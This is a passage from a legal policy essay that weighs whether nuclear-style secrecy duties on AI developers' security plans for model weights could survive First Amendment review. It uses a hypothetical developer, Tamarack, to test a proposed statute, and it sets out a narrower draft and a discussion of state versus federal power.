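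Nuclear plans also describe buildings that stay in place for decades. Tamarack can change a password today and move its weights to another data centre much faster than a plant can move a pump room. Some details, such as the layout of a data centre, would stay useful to a thief for years, but many would go out of date within weeks. An SGI-style duty with no general expiry date would therefore make less sense for AI.

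AI security also overlaps with open research. The guards' patrol times at one reactor have little scientific value, but a new way to stop an employee from copying weights could protect every developer. Even in the Atomic Energy Act, Congress said the government should encourage the sharing of scientific information to allow a "free interchange of ideas and criticism".

Researchers disagree about how much secrecy helps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that experience with computer security "strongly suggests" that AI developers can't rely on hiding how their systems work. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) likewise compares the arguments against openness in AI with older ones in computer security. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that governments may need to restrict the publication of methods that let people train powerful models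 more cheaply. These positions are partly compatible, because only some safeguards depend on secrecy. Tamarack's two-person rule should still work if everyone knows about it, but the maintenance account is safe only until someone who would misuse it learns that it exists.

AI security is also a subject of political debate. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing new models, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. A columnist at Semafor pointed out that the government does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. Nuclear security has its critics too, but the basic rules for reactors have been public for decades, while lawmakers are still deciding what the rules for AI should be. A court would be wary of keeping evidence about Tamarack's failures out of that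 debate.

The comparison is strongest when a plan identifies a weakness that someone could exploit to hurt outsiders. The steps for using the maintenance account are like the response times at a nuclear plant, since an attacker could use either and the people at risk had no part in creating the weakness. The AI case is worse in one way, because a plant can change its defences after a leak, but Tamarack can't recover weights that a thief has copied. Zhang and Henderson made a similar point in *AI "Born Secret"?* about models that developers release openly with nuclear secrets inside them.

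### Weights, test results and training methods

Congress would have the best case for keeping secret any access details in an AI security plan, such as network maps, credentials and unfixed flaws. These details reveal little about how AI works, and a stranger would mainly use them to break in.

The weights themselves may not count as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine, while people use source code to express ideas to each other. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, went further and called sharing weights conduct. If they are right, Congress could ban copying Tamarack's weights much more easily than it could ban describing how Tamarack guards them. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

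Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, took a broader view of what the First Amendment protects. He argued that it covers AI outputs, because people have a right to receive information, as well as a company's choices about training data, the goals it gives a model and the limits it sets on answers. That argument would matter if Tamarack's plan had to explain which answers its model refuses to give, but it is much less relevant to who holds the keys.

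Training methods are a harder case. Mark and Scher thought the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, though not the weights those algorithms produce. They relied partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of State*, in which a mathematician challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software. A federal trial court agreed that the licence rule restrained his speech, but the case set no binding precedent. If Tamarack put a new training method in its security plan, the draft law could make publishable research a protected secret simply because it appeared in the plan.

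Mark and Scher cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to defend restrictions on releasing dangerous models. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress ban training and other help for designated terrorist groups without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The case does suggest that preventing a future harm can be a compelling interest. But the people who challenged the law wanted to work with those groups, while the engineer and the reporter are not working with anyone who wants to steal the weights. The Court also noted that the law left the challengers free to speak independently.

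A single page of test results can contain both information that should be public and information that should stay secret. Suppose Tamarack's model gave a complete method for making a nerve agent in 12 of 50 trials. The public could use that figure to judge how dangerous the model is, but the 12 answers themselves could help someone make the poison. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that would allow the two to be separated. At one level, researchers share sensitive material only with vetted people who can check the work. At another, they announce that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk falls. Congress could protect the 12 answers this way and exempt the figure from the secrecy rule.

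### A narrower draft

Congress could preserve much of the secrecy rule by limiting it to information whose disclosure would make the theft of model weights or sabotage of a developer's systems significantly more likely. Section 147 similarly ties secrecy to a defined harm.

It could then add a closed list of details to keep secret, such as credentials, network maps, alarm settings and uncorrected flaws. The list itself should be public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* noted that export controls have worked this way for decades, with published thresholds for things such as encryption strength.

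The rule should not cover information that is already public. Section 2168 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, which covers unclassified information about nuclear defence programmes, is an example to avoid. It lets the Secretary of Energy judge the danger of a disclosure as if the information had never been available. An AI agency with that power could try to stop the engineer from discussing two-person approval, even though anyone can read about it. Section 2166 is a better model because it lets the NRC restrict information only where a law grants that power.

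An exception to the secrecy rule for evidence of danger or lawbreaking would let people disclose that a control had failed, but not how to exploit the failure. Without this exception, a company could use secrecy to hide the problems the law is supposed to fix. Lawfare raised a similar concern about proposed AI transparency laws, whose trade-secret exemptions could let companies remove safety-critical information.

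The duty should end when the company fixes the flaw, or after 90 days unless a judge extends it. The deadline would put some pressure on Tamarack to act. But a flaw that takes six months to repair would still be dangerous on day 91, so the judge would need the power to grant more time.

If someone objected to the duty, the Agency would have to go to court within five days and prove its case, and the judge would have to rule quickly. The Ninth Circuit might not require all of this, but the extra procedure would help the government defend a rule about information the company itself created.

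The engineer should also be able to report the account to the Agency, or to its inspector general or Congress, since the Agency itself might be at fault. A 2026 discussion draft of a federal AI law would give whistleblowers their jobs back and twice their lost pay if a company punished them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

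Finally, Congress could drop the general duty on outsiders. The Attorney General could still ask a judge for a temporary order blocking publication, but would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Hackers who stole a plan would remain liable for the break-in.

| What someone wants to say | Five-clause draft | Narrower draft |
|---|---|---|
| Managers ignored a security warning for two months | Arguably banned for everyone | Allowed for everyone |
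| Three of 14 engineers can copy the weights alone | Banned for everyone | Allowed for everyone, as evidence that Tamarack broke its plan |
| The account's name and how to use it | Banned for everyone | Banned for Tamarack and the engineer until Tamarack closes the account, and for the reporter only under a short court order |

With these changes, the duty on insiders would look strong, and the duty on the developer would have a reasonable chance of surviving strict scrutiny. But thieves would learn some useful facts. A spy who reads that three engineers can each copy the weights alone might try to find out who they are and bribe one. The narrower draft allows that risk because a rule that hid the fact would also let Tamarack hide its own violation, and because Tamarack can remove the risk by closing the account.

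### Could a state pass the secrecy clauses?

The First Amendment limits states as well as Congress. In the most similar cases, Virginia, West Virginia and Florida all lost when they tried to punish people for revealing true information. The federal government won the *Twitter* case partly because judges give significant weight to its findings about national security. Judges would probably defer less to a state attorney general who said that foreign spies might use the reporter's article.

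A state could most easily apply the third clause to its own officials and to auditors who agree to its terms. California already limits access to developers' confidential risk summaries within its emergency services office. But a state could not stop Tamarack's engineer from giving evidence to Congress or reporting a violation to a federal agency if federal law protected her right to do so.

The fourth clause would be harder for a state to adopt, because developers operate nationwide. If Texas banned Tamarack from disclosing its plan while California required it to publish a description of how it secures its model weights, Tamarack might be unable to obey both. It could argue that Texas was unduly burdening interstate commerce as well as restricting speech. The fifth clause would be even weaker, especially against a reporter who lived and published in another state.

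Federal law may already bar states from regulating some subjects. Zhang and Henderson argued that the Atomic Energy Act might give the federal government exclusive control over the risk of AI models revealing nuclear weapons secrets. Their argument could affect a state rule about tests of a model's nuclear knowledge, but it would not obviously apply to a rule about keys and passwords. They also questioned whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to work out the same secrets.

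Congress could remove more of the states' power. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would, for three years after enactment, override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would not override general laws, such as those on contracts, or laws on how people use AI. The summary doesn't make clear whether a duty to keep security plans secret would count as a rule about development. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far for advanced AI, but thought that, as written, its sweeping limits on state law would make it do more harm than good.

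That draft would require large developers to publish how they protect their weights, with redactions for security. Its summary lists no secrecy duty for members of the public. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill introduced in July 2026, would also set national standards for transparency and audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

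A president probably could not impose the five clauses by executive order. Mark and Scher concluded that agencies would need new legislation from Congress before they could license AI models or classify AI research, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of such importance. A duty of silence that covered every developer, employee and reporter in the country would presumably need new legislation too.
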